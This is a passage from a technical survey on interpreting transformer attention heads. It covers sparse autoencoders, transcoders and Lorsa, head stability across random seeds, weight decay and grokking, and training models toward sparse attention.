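If heads are the wrong units, researchers can try to learn better ones from the model's activity. Three methods train a large collection of units, only a few of which are active at any token. Each unit writes along a single direction, which separates the behaviours of a polysemantic head and combines contributions from heads that share a behaviour. The methods differ in how they treat the attention pattern.

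#### Attention-output autoencoders

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on attention head outputs in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. For each layer, they concatenated the weighted averages of values from all the heads, just before W_O, and decomposed the resulting vector into features.

Researchers inspected 30 random autoencoder features from each attention layer of GPT-2 small and judged 80 percent of them interpretable on average. One feature, for example, predicts "board" after "black" if "blackboard" appeared earlier. They also replaced each attention layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This preserved between 76 and 99 percent of the improvement in loss that the layer normally provides, depending on the layer.

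The features also helped identify a signal used in indirect object identification, where GPT-2 small has to pick the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that some heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but not what the signal was. The autoencoder features suggested that it records whether that name first came before or after the "and" in a phrase like "John and Mary". To test this without the autoencoder, the researchers patched in activity from prompts with different names and extra text but the same order around "and". The model kept 93 percent of its preference for the right name, compared with 43 percent when they changed only "and" to "alongside".

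An autoencoder trained on attention output lets a researcher trace a feature back to the tokens that contributed to it, but it does not explain the attention pattern itself.

#### Multi-token transcoders

A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the vector it receives. The multi-token version from Jermyn and colleagues adds movement between tokens. Each unit *k* has a strength zₖⱼ at every source token *j* and its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns:

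strength of unit *k* at token *i* = Σⱼ (Σₕ cₖₕ Aʰᵢⱼ) zₖⱼ

The learned numbers cₖₕ measure how much unit *k* uses head *h*. A unit therefore has a fixed relation to the heads, unlike an autoencoder feature, and a researcher can look at what activates it at both the source and destination tokens.

Jermyn and colleagues trained 100,000 such units on an 18-layer transformer. One attends to surprising tokens, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s, or the first place where repetitive code breaks its pattern. Units for induction relied mainly on known induction heads, and units that used similar mixtures of heads often had related meanings. The method reuses the patterns Aʰ from the original model, so it shows where information moves but doesn't explain why.

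#### Lorsa

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, went a step further and replaced the whole attention layer. Their method, Lorsa, trains thousands of small heads to reproduce the layer's output. Each has an attention pattern A and reads one direction w_v at the attended tokens:

strength at token *i* = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w_v · xⱼ)

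For the language model Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads per layer, about 6,000 Lorsa heads were trained per layer, and only the 64 most active were kept at each token. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 were trained per layer and 128 were kept.

On the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in Llama respond to the first number. One is active when that number is between 27 and 43, another when it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and the third when it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more heads identify 62 in the same way.

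To compare interpretability, He and colleagues had a language model describe each unit and then predict its activity from that description. In 24 comparisons with attention-output autoencoders on Pythia, Lorsa scored better in 6, worse in 3 and about the same in 15. Both methods scored lower in deeper layers.

Lorsa learns its own QK circuits, so in principle it could explain why a head attends where it does. But these circuits have as many dimensions as those of the original heads. Groups of Lorsa heads also share the same QK circuit, with 64 heads per group in Pythia and 128 in Llama, and He and colleagues worry that this sharing may prevent anyone from understanding the heads independently.

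The learned patterns may also differ from the model's own. Lorsa left 11.3 percent of the variation in the output unexplained when it learned its QK weights from a random start, and 12.4 percent when it kept the original ones. The better fit does not necessarily mean that the model computes the learned patterns. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) lists identifiability and stability problems among the known drawbacks of learned replacements, and instead works directly with the original QK matrices.

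Most Lorsa heads never activate, and neither do most features in comparable attention-output autoencoders. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) treats the low dimensionality of attention outputs as a challenge for such methods. It initializes each Lorsa head within the directions that an original head uses.

In the 2026 conference version of the paper, He and colleagues report heads that perform induction on characters within tokens. They also describe a toy transformer in which Lorsa helped reveal clean circuits across the whole model. In February 2026, according to OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* project page, the same research group combined Lorsa with transcoders for the MLPs to replace every layer of a language model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate circuit graphs from such a replacement for Qwen3-1.7B.

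#### The cost of one direction per unit

Luger and colleagues point out a weakness of all three methods, which is that they have to split a behaviour that writes in many directions, such as copying, into many units. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the form "this token is next by induction", each for a different token. One rule describes them all, but the method lists them separately, so a person has to notice the rule.

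### How often researchers have found each cause

#### Polysemantic heads

The best-known estimate comes from Kissane and colleagues' 2024 survey of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. In their autoencoders, each feature direction dᵢ consists of one slice per head, and the length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature:

share of head *k* in feature *i* = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / Σₘ ‖dᵢₘ‖

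For each head, they inspected the ten features with the largest shares. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimated that about 90 percent of the heads perform at least two tasks.

The autoencoder features for one of these heads suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also predicts the random-looking characters at the end of some web links. In a check that didn't use the autoencoder, ablating this head raised the loss on test sets for both tasks more than ablating any other head in its layer.

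The other heads did not get such a check, and the estimate depends on a person recognising what ten features have in common. A person could miss the connection in Claude's answer-selection head, where the features for quizzes and dialogues look unrelated until one thinks of relevant content as the link. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed patterns at some levels of abstraction. Ten related features also don't prove that a head has only one behaviour, so the true share could be higher or lower than 90 percent.

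According to He and colleagues, an earlier post by members of the same team reported failed attempts to interpret more than 90 percent of GPT-2's heads. The survey as published in 2024 instead found several roles for most heads, many of them easy to name.

#### Attention superposition

Some evidence for superposition comes from a toy model. Anthropic researchers generated data with five artificial heads and trained a model with only two heads to reproduce their combined output. The model received the five true attention patterns and learned how to mix them. It arranged the five behaviours across the two heads in a geometric layout like the one that features form when a network has too few neurons. This happened when each behaviour's OV circuit was sparse, but generally not when it was dense. The experiment shows that superposition can arise when there are too few heads, although the researchers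 built that shortage into the task. An earlier toy model had a simple two-head solution that its designers had overlooked.

Jermyn and colleagues looked for superposition in a real language model by restricting each multi-token transcoder unit to a single head. For the same reconstruction error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active units, and its units more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. In their detailed discussion, they called this a moderate update towards superposition, but in the summary they called it "significant evidence".

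The same notes report that behaviours may also extend across layers. For the same error, an autoencoder trained on the values from two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders. However, the unrestricted transcoder can combine patterns more freely and can subtract one from another, so it might fit better even if the model doesn't organise its behaviours that way.

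He and colleagues measured how much each original head contributes to each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M, then counted how many original heads it takes to account for 90 percent of the total:

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| One | About 1/2 |
| Two | About 1/4 |
| Three | About 1/8 |
| More than three | About 1/8 |

About 25 percent of the learned units are spread across several heads, according to the paper's main text. The detailed count in the appendix gives about half, with 25 percent needing three or more heads. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

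Luger and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2026 that they had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. Jermyn is an author of both Anthropic papers, but the two groups use different standards of evidence. Jermyn and colleagues count a unit as spread out if several heads contribute to it. Luger and colleagues want to see a specific behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear when a few heads are viewed together. They would also accept a behaviour hidden in the weak attention of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when it attends strongly.

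In one of He and colleagues' examples, a Lorsa head that performs induction for the word "you" draws almost equally on two original heads. This example passes the first test but probably not the second, because both original heads are induction heads and a researcher could discover the behaviour by looking at either one. Luger and colleagues exclude a similar case in Claude, where several heads together determine when to break a line, because each head is interpretable on its own.

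Heads that seem to share a behaviour may also divide it between them. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in the same layer, and Kissane and colleagues found that one works mainly when at least two tokens in a row match the earlier text. When they changed the text so that only one token matched, that head's average induction score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head still scored 0.43.

The statistical results make some form of sharing between heads likely, but they don't show that sharing is why particular heads are unreadable. Showing that would require the kind of example Luger and colleagues are looking for.

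#### High rank

None of these studies counts how many heads have a single high-rank behaviour, and the answer-selection head is only a possible example. But attempts to explain attention with simple pieces have had problems. When He and colleagues gave Lorsa's queries and keys fewer dimensions than the 64 used by the original heads in Pythia-160M, performance fell sharply, even with the same total number of parameters.

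Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from rank-one pieces, each pairing one query feature with one key feature. They could not match the original patterns closely with a reasonably small number of active pieces. About 1,000 pieces, all for induction, contributed nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more did not help. The researchers suspected that rank-one pieces are too simple, but a training problem could also explain the failure.

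Some researchers expected attention behaviours to fall into two classes by OV rank, with many narrow, low-rank ones like skip-trigrams and a few broad, high-rank ones like copying. To test this, they grouped units that drew on the same heads, since a behaviour that writes in many directions should appear as a large group. Group sizes varied smoothly from small to large, which suggests no natural boundary between low-rank and high-rank behaviours.

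A head may still be simple on any one input. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) splits the QK circuits of Pythia heads into rank-one parts and measures how much each part contributes to attention between particular tokens. In heads that help the model choose the right name in a sentence, a few parts tended to account for more of this attention at the end of training than at the start. A QK circuit can still have high rank overall if different inputs use different parts, as they would in an induction head that matches many tokens.

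Luger and colleagues leave open whether most behaviours need only two to six dimensions, a range researchers have interpreted before, or whether some need nearly all the dimensions a head has. They would like someone to explain a single high-rank behaviour in full, with a description that holds across all kinds of text.

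## How ordinary training settings change attention patterns

Engineers choose a model's optimiser, weight decay, training length and attention function to make it predict well, and they usually pick the random seed arbitrarily. All of these can change attention patterns, but few studies have tested whether they change readability. Most measure something that is easier to compute:

| Measure | What it records | Why it can differ from readability |
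|---|---|---|
| Seed stability | How closely a head matches some head in another training run | Every run may learn the same pattern without anyone being able to state its rule |
| Sharpness | How few tokens receive most of the attention | A head can attend to a single token that nobody could have predicted |
| Similarity between heads | How alike the patterns of a layer's heads are on the same text | Heads may be alike because none of them has learned anything |

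### Random seeds and head stability

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models with the same architecture and training data learn the same attention heads when they start from different random weights. They trained models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and used one of two optimisers. Each of these had 50 runs on two billion tokens of text. The other two were versions of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, and had five runs each on nine billion tokens.

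To score a head *h*, the researchers compared its run with each of the others:

1. They gave both models the same 100 prompts and turned each attention pattern into one long list of numbers.
2. For every head *g* in the same layer of the other model, they computed the cosine similarity between its list and that of *h*, averaged over the prompts.
3. They kept the highest average, which belongs to the best match for *h*.
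4. They averaged this best-match score over all the other runs.

With *N* runs in total, the stability of *h* is:

S(h) = 1/(N − 1) · Σₙ max_g meanₚ cos(A_h(p), A_g(p))

Here *n* indexes the other runs and *p* indexes the prompts. The search for the best match is necessary because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the third head in one run may correspond to the seventh in another.

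In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was near the middle. In an eight-layer model with MLPs and eight heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. When the researchers let a head match heads in any layer, scores rose only slightly. The best match was still usually at a similar depth, although matches for middle-layer heads were spread more widely over neighbouring layers.

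The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues used a different measure for this comparison, which checks whether two models arrange the same prompts in a similar way, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret. But the result is consistent with the models predicting text about equally well despite having different heads.

The researchers also ablated each head and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. In deeper layers, removing the less stable heads tended to hurt prediction more than removing others in the same layer. The correlations were small and noisy, and each was calculated from only 8 to 16 heads. If the trend is real, some of the heads most worth explaining are also among the least likely to reappear in another training run.

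### Whether stable heads are just simple

Two heads can have a high stability score and still do different things. Suppose one head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to the previous token, while another gives 0.9 to the first token and 0.1 to the current one. In any row where these are three different tokens, the cosine similarity is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. But if the first token's value vector is close to zero, as it often is, one head writes information almost entirely from the previous token and the other from the current token.

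Diffuse attention patterns also tend to have high cosine similarity, even when they favour different tokens. For example, the rows (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Two sharp rows that favour different tokens have a cosine similarity close to zero.

Bali and colleagues' data suggest that this matters. They compared each head with the others in its layer in the same run and found that heads in early and late layers resemble one another, while those in the middle layers are more distinct. The layers with the most stable heads are therefore also the ones with the most interchangeable heads. When all the heads in a layer are alike, almost any of them will match a head in another run well, so a high score is weak evidence that a particular head has reappeared. Comparing each head's best match with its average match would help to show whether the head has reappeared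 or the layer's heads are just alike, but the paper reports stability and similarity within a layer separately.

Some heads probably score as stable because their patterns are simple, but nobody knows how many. Heads in the middle layers had worse matches, though part of the difference may come from how sharp or distinctive their patterns are rather than how much their function varies.

Stability scores also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which Bali and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of interactions in longer text. Some of this drop comes from the measure itself. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the attention matrix is the same for every head. If two heads each attend to a single token per row and choose different tokens in every later row, their similarity is 1 divided by the number of tokens, which is 0.2 for 5 tokens and 0.02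 for 50.

### Query weights and the optimiser

Bali and colleagues found that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between the average norm (overall size) of a layer's W_Q matrices and the layer's stability was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. Two-layer models can't add evidence because two points always give a correlation of exactly 1 or −1.

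Other things being equal, larger query weights push attention scores further apart, which makes the pattern sharper. Sharp patterns are harder to match than diffuse ones, so the correlation may partly reflect sharpness.

If large weights reduce stability, weight decay should increase it. Bali and colleagues tested this by comparing two common optimisers. Adam adjusts the step for each weight according to its recent gradients. AdamW does the same but also shrinks every weight a little at each step:

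new weight = old weight − η · (Adam's step) − η · λ · (old weight)

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. In most of the AdamW runs, η was 0.0001 and λ was 0.1, so weight decay shrank each weight by one part in 100,000 per step. After 100,000 steps, a weight that received no gradient would have shrunk to about 37 percent of its original size.

AdamW clearly increased stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the attention-only models. The gains were small in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. The models' ability to predict text hardly changed.

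The comparison for GPT-2 small is less controlled than the others because its AdamW runs used twice the learning rate of its Adam runs, while the smaller models used the same rate for both. Bali and colleagues confirmed that AdamW kept the heads' outputs smaller, which supports their explanation. But if AdamW also made attention more diffuse, that alone could raise the scores. The experiment tests stability, so it doesn't show that a person would find the heads trained with AdamW easier to read.

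### Grokking in modular addition

A reverse-engineered one-layer model provides more direct evidence about weight decay and readability. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with four heads and an MLP to add numbers modulo 113. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 7 + 8 = 3. The model saw 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs in training.

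The model soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

#### The algorithm the model learned

The model represents each number as a set of angles, combines the angles of the two inputs, and scores each possible answer *c* approximately like this:

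logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The frequency *k* takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and αₖ is a constant. Every cosine equals 1 for the correct answer. One frequency would not separate the answers reliably. With *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still has a cosine of 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer has a cosine of −0.99.

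This compact formula explains 95 percent of the variation in the logits. It is also faithful to the model, because removing any of the five frequencies from the logits worsened the model's performance, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70 percent.

The attention patterns are periodic too. In one head, attention from the equals sign to the first number rises and falls with a frequency of 35 as the two inputs change. A researcher can see this by plotting that weight for every pair of inputs, but not from a heat map of a single sum, which would show only a few weights.

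#### What weight decay does

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to follow the model's progress. They measured how well it could do with only those frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training data without them. This revealed three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The model learns the training pairs without using the five frequencies |
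| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | It relies on them more and more, although its loss on unseen pairs stays flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removes the memorised solution, and the model generalises |

The general solution needs smaller weights than memorisation, so weight decay favours it. With less weight decay, the model took much longer to generalise, and with no weight decay or other regularisation it did not generalise. The delay also depends on the amount of data, and when the training set was large enough, performance on seen and unseen pairs improved together.

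Longer training and weight decay made this model easier to read. Halfway through circuit formation, the weights still contained both solutions. During cleanup, the embedding and output weights became concentrated on far fewer frequencies, which made the algorithm easier to identify. This is direct evidence about readability, but it comes from one small task that a short, exact rule can solve.

### Why attention may learn late

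In *Grokking as Structural Inference*, Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026) propose an explanation of grokking that centres on attention. They analyse a one-layer, one-head transformer on tasks where the answer depends on a few informative tokens.

Suppose two inputs differ in one informative token, which receives an attention weight of about α. The head averages value vectors, so changing that token can move its output by at most about αΔ, where Δ measures how far apart the relevant value vectors can be. If the MLP multiplies any difference by at most *L*, and two different answers require outputs at least *c* apart, then:

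α ≥ c / (LΔ)

With invented values of *c* = 1, *L* = 5 and Δ = 2, every informative token needs an attention weight of at least 0.1. A steeper MLP could work with smaller attention weights, but Hidajat and colleagues argue that an MLP steep enough to do so would memorise instead of generalising.

This condition sets a minimum for each informative token but doesn't determine the whole pattern. In modular addition, a head could meet it by always splitting its attention equally between the two numbers, or by using weights that vary with the inputs, as in the model Nanda and colleagues studied.

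The delay arises because the MLP learns the training answers before the head has found the informative tokens. The loss then falls almost to zero, and with it the gradient that would teach the head where to attend. Hidajat and colleagues prove that this gradient is limited by the square root of the loss, so when the loss falls by a factor of 10,000, the limit falls by a factor of 100. The head improves only after weight decay has shrunk the MLP so much that it can no longer hold the memorised answers. The estimated wait is:

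wait ≈ (2/λ) · log(MLP norm after memorising / largest norm that generalises)

Halving the weight decay therefore doubles the wait.

In experiments on addition modulo 113, a model with the right MLP norm stayed at chance when its attention was forced onto irrelevant tokens. A model with the right attention but no control of the norm generalised only partly. Adding a penalty for attention that differs from the correct pattern shortened the delay in generalisation roughly in proportion to the penalty's strength, up to a limit. The penalty requires knowing the correct pattern before training, which is rarely possible for ordinary text.

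The two accounts of grokking differ about the plateau before the model generalises. Hidajat and colleagues describe attention as almost stalled for much of the plateau, whereas Nanda and colleagues found steady progress towards the general solution. Both may be right, since Nanda and colleagues measured progress in the logits of a four-head model, not in attention.

### Too little and too much weight decay

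Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, varied weight decay over a much wider range. The main model had four layers with eight heads each and learned addition modulo 97 from half of all possible pairs. Its behaviour fell into three regimes:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.016 | The model memorises and almost never generalises |
| 0.1 to 2 | About 90 to 100 percent of runs generalise, after about 1,090 epochs at 0.1 and 83 at 2 |
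| 10 | All heads in a layer have identical attention patterns, and the model does not generalise |

The lower boundary comes from a curve fitted to 210 runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.011 to 0.020. It varies with the training setup. When Verma pooled four arithmetic operations under a different training schedule, the boundary for the small model was 0.008. Model size also matters. A model with 85 million parameters collapsed at a weight decay of 1, where the small one generalised reliably. Three kinds of network without attention also had a threshold for generalising, so the threshold is not specific to attention heads.

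If weight decay is strong enough to push the query and key weights towards zero, every attention score will be about the same, which would explain the identical patterns. Such heads are very easy to describe because they attend equally to everything, but they don't pick out particular tokens.

Training length changed the patterns even while accuracy stayed the same. Verma tracked the average cosine similarity between heads in the same layer. It rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time the model generalised, then fell to 0.88 over the next few thousand epochs. Someone inspecting the model early would have seen eight nearly identical heads in each layer, and later more varied heads, with the same test accuracy both times.

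Further training could also undo the result. Of 20 runs that continued for 20,000 epochs, four lost their ability to generalise. In one long run that Verma describes, test accuracy fell to 0.46 and the heads became almost identical again.

Differences between heads are a weak proxy for readability here because the inputs are only three tokens long, which leaves few ways for patterns to differ. Verma also reset two of the eight heads when the heads varied most in how widely they spread their attention. This reduced the variation, but every run still generalised and final accuracy did not change, so the model didn't need all the specialisation it normally developed.

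The task may not require learned attention patterns. Verma cites a 2026 paper by Yıldırım in which a transformer restricted to uniform attention avoided the grokking delay without weight decay. As with bracket matching, solving the task doesn't guarantee a particular attention pattern.

### Sharp patterns that appear suddenly

Chance can affect when a sharp attention pattern forms. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), using a single-layer transformer with eight heads and a task where they knew which tokens mattered.

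The model reads 16 random bits and must then produce 16 more. Each new bit depends on three of the original bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each output position uses a different set of three, which stays fixed throughout a training run, so the model has to find 16 sets of three tokens.

The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped in steps, each corresponding to the model learning one output position. In the example the researchers examined closely, two heads changed at the same moment from nearly uniform attention to attending to the correct bits for that position. Runs with different seeds learned the positions in different orders and at different times.

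Finding only some of the bits doesn't help predict the answer, which helps to explain the sudden steps. If a head has found two of the three bits, the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, because it depends on the third. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight, and tasks that depended on about half the bits were the hardest. With 32 original bits, the model almost always failed to learn within 10,000 steps unless each answer depended on one bit or on all of them.

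Baherwani and colleagues then raised the attention scores for the correct bits in every head. The long plateaus disappeared, and the model learned smoothly and almost immediately. When each answer depended on eight of 16 bits, a normal model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model with the raised scores learned the task in under 1,000. Finding the right tokens was therefore much harder than combining them.

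The number of heads and the length of the input also affected how quickly the patterns appeared. More heads helped on this task even when the total width stayed the same, perhaps because each head can search separately. In a second task, where a four-layer model had to attend to a few neighbouring cells in an earlier row, longer inputs produced longer plateaus. With rows of 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps unless the researchers biased its attention towards the right cells.

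This evidence bears closely on whether attention patterns are readable, because the researchers could compare each pattern with a known rule. It also shows that a nearly uniform pattern may mean only that the model hasn't yet learned a better one.

#### The same effect in language models

Baherwani and colleagues looked for similar jumps in Pythia language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs at each size. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared suddenly, at different times in different runs. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but at 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

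To test whether attention caused the jump, the researchers took the checkpoint just before it and replaced the patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the checkpoint just after. This recovered most of the improvement. Two of the heads attended roughly uniformly before the jump and followed clear rules after it, one attending to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied.

The researchers selected the clear examples. Many of the heads with the largest effects were learning to attend to the first token, and the researchers excluded any head whose attention to that token had increased at every position. They then displayed heads with recognisable patterns, but did not report how many of the 16 heads a person could describe.

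Chance also matters for the well-studied circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the correct name. Baherwani and colleagues found that, at around the size of GPT-2 small, models from most training runs couldn't complete their example sentence correctly. Many models of similar size may therefore have no counterpart to this circuit.

### Attention sinks and alternatives to softmax

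Softmax leads many heads to attend to the first token, called an attention sink, when they have little to contribute. Training length also affects attention patterns, since Baherwani and colleagues saw sinks develop gradually in the Pythia models.

In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analyse what happens when heads have no harmless token to attend to. In their mathematical model, every token is a vector of random noise, and one also contains a signal. The heads must find that token and reproduce it. The model's prediction is the plain average of the heads' outputs, and it has no W_V that could make some tokens contribute nothing.

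Suppose there are ten tokens and two heads. One head puts all its attention on the right token, and the other spreads its attention equally. Averaging the two heads gives the right token a weight of 0.55 and each of the others 0.05, so the second head weakens the signal and adds noise.

One alternative is softmax-1, which adds an extra term to the denominator. In its simplest form it is:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (1 + Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ))

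If three tokens all have a score of −3, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.33. Softmax-1 gives each 0.04, for a total of 0.13, so the head almost switches off. When scores are high, the extra 1 in the denominator barely changes the weights. Sagitova and colleagues replace the 1 with a learned number and rescale the output by a learned factor.

They also propose Bayes-softmax, in which all heads share one denominator. A head with low scores everywhere then loses influence to heads with higher scores. They prove that Bayes-softmax can reach the lowest possible error in their model, and that ordinary softmax generally cannot.

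Their analysis also predicts that heads specialise late. At first, all the heads move together towards the average signal. They begin to diverge only after a delay that grows with the logarithm of the vector length and varies between runs with the random initialisation. Heads that look redundant early in training may therefore become distinct later.

Another approach is gating, which multiplies each head's output by a learned factor that can depend on the input. Sagitova and colleagues cite earlier work in which gating improved performance. They measured prediction error, not readability, but the formulas imply that the two approaches would affect a heat map differently. With softmax-1, a row whose weights sum to 0.13 shows that the head is nearly inactive. With a gate applied after attention, the row still sums to one and can look sharp even when the gate is almost closed, so a researcher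 would need to check the gate before interpreting the pattern.

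## Training models to have sparse attention or weights

A language model's training loss depends only on its predictions, so two models that predict equally well get the same loss, even if one uses a single attention head to move a fact between tokens and the other uses sixty. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, conclude that better tools for reading models can help only to a limited extent, because a model trained without a reward for simple algorithms may learn ones too complicated for anyone to follow. They therefore add such a reward to training.

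Ordinary training can produce readable parts, but it doesn't do so reliably. Weight decay, which favours small weights, helped a model trained on modular addition settle on a compact rule. Ordinary training also produces induction heads, though no one designs it to. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders.

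### A gate on every attention edge

An attention edge is one head's link from one token to another, which corresponds to one cell of a heat map. Softmax never makes an edge exactly zero, so a simple penalty would leave many small weights that still carry information. Draye and colleagues instead give every edge a gate that is either open (1) or closed (0). The gate opens at random, with a probability that depends on the query and key:

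Gᵢⱼ = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ), and 0 otherwise

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The head computes its attention pattern A as usual, then multiplies each weight by its gate:

outputᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

In the "Mary said she" example, the gates for "she" would be:

| Attending from "she" | to Mary | to said | to she |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of query and key | 4 | 0 | 2 |
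| Attention weight | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Probability that the gate is open | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Subtracting 6 from all three dot products leaves the attention weights unchanged but lowers the gate probabilities to 0.12, 0.002 and 0.02, which almost switches the head off. A gated head therefore doesn't need an attention sink.

The penalty is the expected number of open gates, which is the sum of their probabilities:

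expected open gates = Σᵢⱼ σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

In the table this is 0.98 + 0.50 + 0.88 = 2.36. Training minimises the total over all heads and layers, on the condition that the prediction loss stays at or below a target τ:

minimise the expected open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

To enforce the condition, Draye and colleagues introduce a multiplier λ and alternate between two kinds of step. One changes the model's weights to reduce the expression below, and the other changes λ to increase it:

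expected open gates + λ (loss − τ)

When the loss is above the target, λ grows and training focuses on prediction. When the loss is below the target, λ shrinks and training closes more gates. The method therefore removes edges until removing more would push the loss above the target, and researchers don't have to set the penalty's strength by hand.

Draye and colleagues reject the simpler option of keeping only the *k* highest-scoring edges for each token, because imposing it on a trained model immediately damages its predictions and every token would get the same number of edges. Their sparse GPT-2 averages less than one open edge per token in each head, so even *k* = 1 would keep too many.

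### From two-digit addition to a 7-billion-parameter model

Draye and colleagues first illustrate the idea with two models, each with four layers and one head per layer, trained to add two-digit numbers. Both gave the correct sums. The ordinary model spread its attention over nearly all the tokens. In the model trained with a penalty on edges, the first layer attended from each digit of the answer to the two digits it had to add, and the second layer attended to the carry only when there was one. In 57 + 68, for example, the tens digit of the answer depends on the 5, the 6 and the 1 carried from 7 + 8.

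This is the paper's clearest case of a readable pattern, although the evidence is a few plotted sums. The penalty applied here while the model was learning the task, whereas the larger models in the main experiments had already learned to predict text before their edges were penalised.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Tokens per training sequence | 64 | 512 |
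| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Edges left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their target losses, which the paper describes as retaining the original loss. However, a rise of 0.02 in loss means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 2 percent, and a rise of 0.04 means it fell by about 4 percent. The sparse OLMo kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks.

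With 0.22 percent of attention edges open, each GPT-2 head has fewer than ten open edges in a passage of 64 tokens. Attention sinks mostly disappeared. The original GPT-2 sent much of its attention to the first token throughout its later layers, while the sparse version sent almost none there from the middle layers on.

To see whether this made circuits smaller, Draye and colleagues ranked heads and edges by activation patching and counted how many they had to keep to explain 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer. They tested GPT-2 on choosing the right name in a sentence and on filling in a year later than one already given, and OLMo on longer sentences about names and a task about documenting Python functions. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

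Some of the drop in edges is automatic, since training had already removed more than 99 percent of them. The drop in heads is more informative because the penalty is on the number of edges, not heads.

### Whether fewer edges are easier to read

A blank cell in a sparse model's heat map is more trustworthy than a pale cell in an ordinary model's, because a closed gate passes nothing on, while a small attention weight still passes on a little. But a short list of open edges doesn't give us a rule for predicting which edges will open on new text.

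In one of the paper's examples, where the prompt repeats a string of letters, explaining 90 percent of the copying took 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version. Draye and colleagues identify the nine as induction heads because each token attends to the token a fixed distance back. But when a string repeats, a head that finds an earlier copy of the current token and a head that always attends the same distance back produce identical patterns. Prompts with different gaps between the copies would distinguish the two.

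They get closer to a rule by tracing how features connected with "large" raise the logit of "small" after the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". Five late heads carried 80 percent of this effect in the sparse model, compared with more than forty heads in the original. All five attended from the last token to "large". Features for "large" and "opposite" determined the keys at that token, and features for text in quotation marks or brackets largely determined the queries. Across ten such analyses, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer edges and 3.4 times fewer heads to explain 90 percent of a connection between features. Each analysis took minutes to compute instead of hours.

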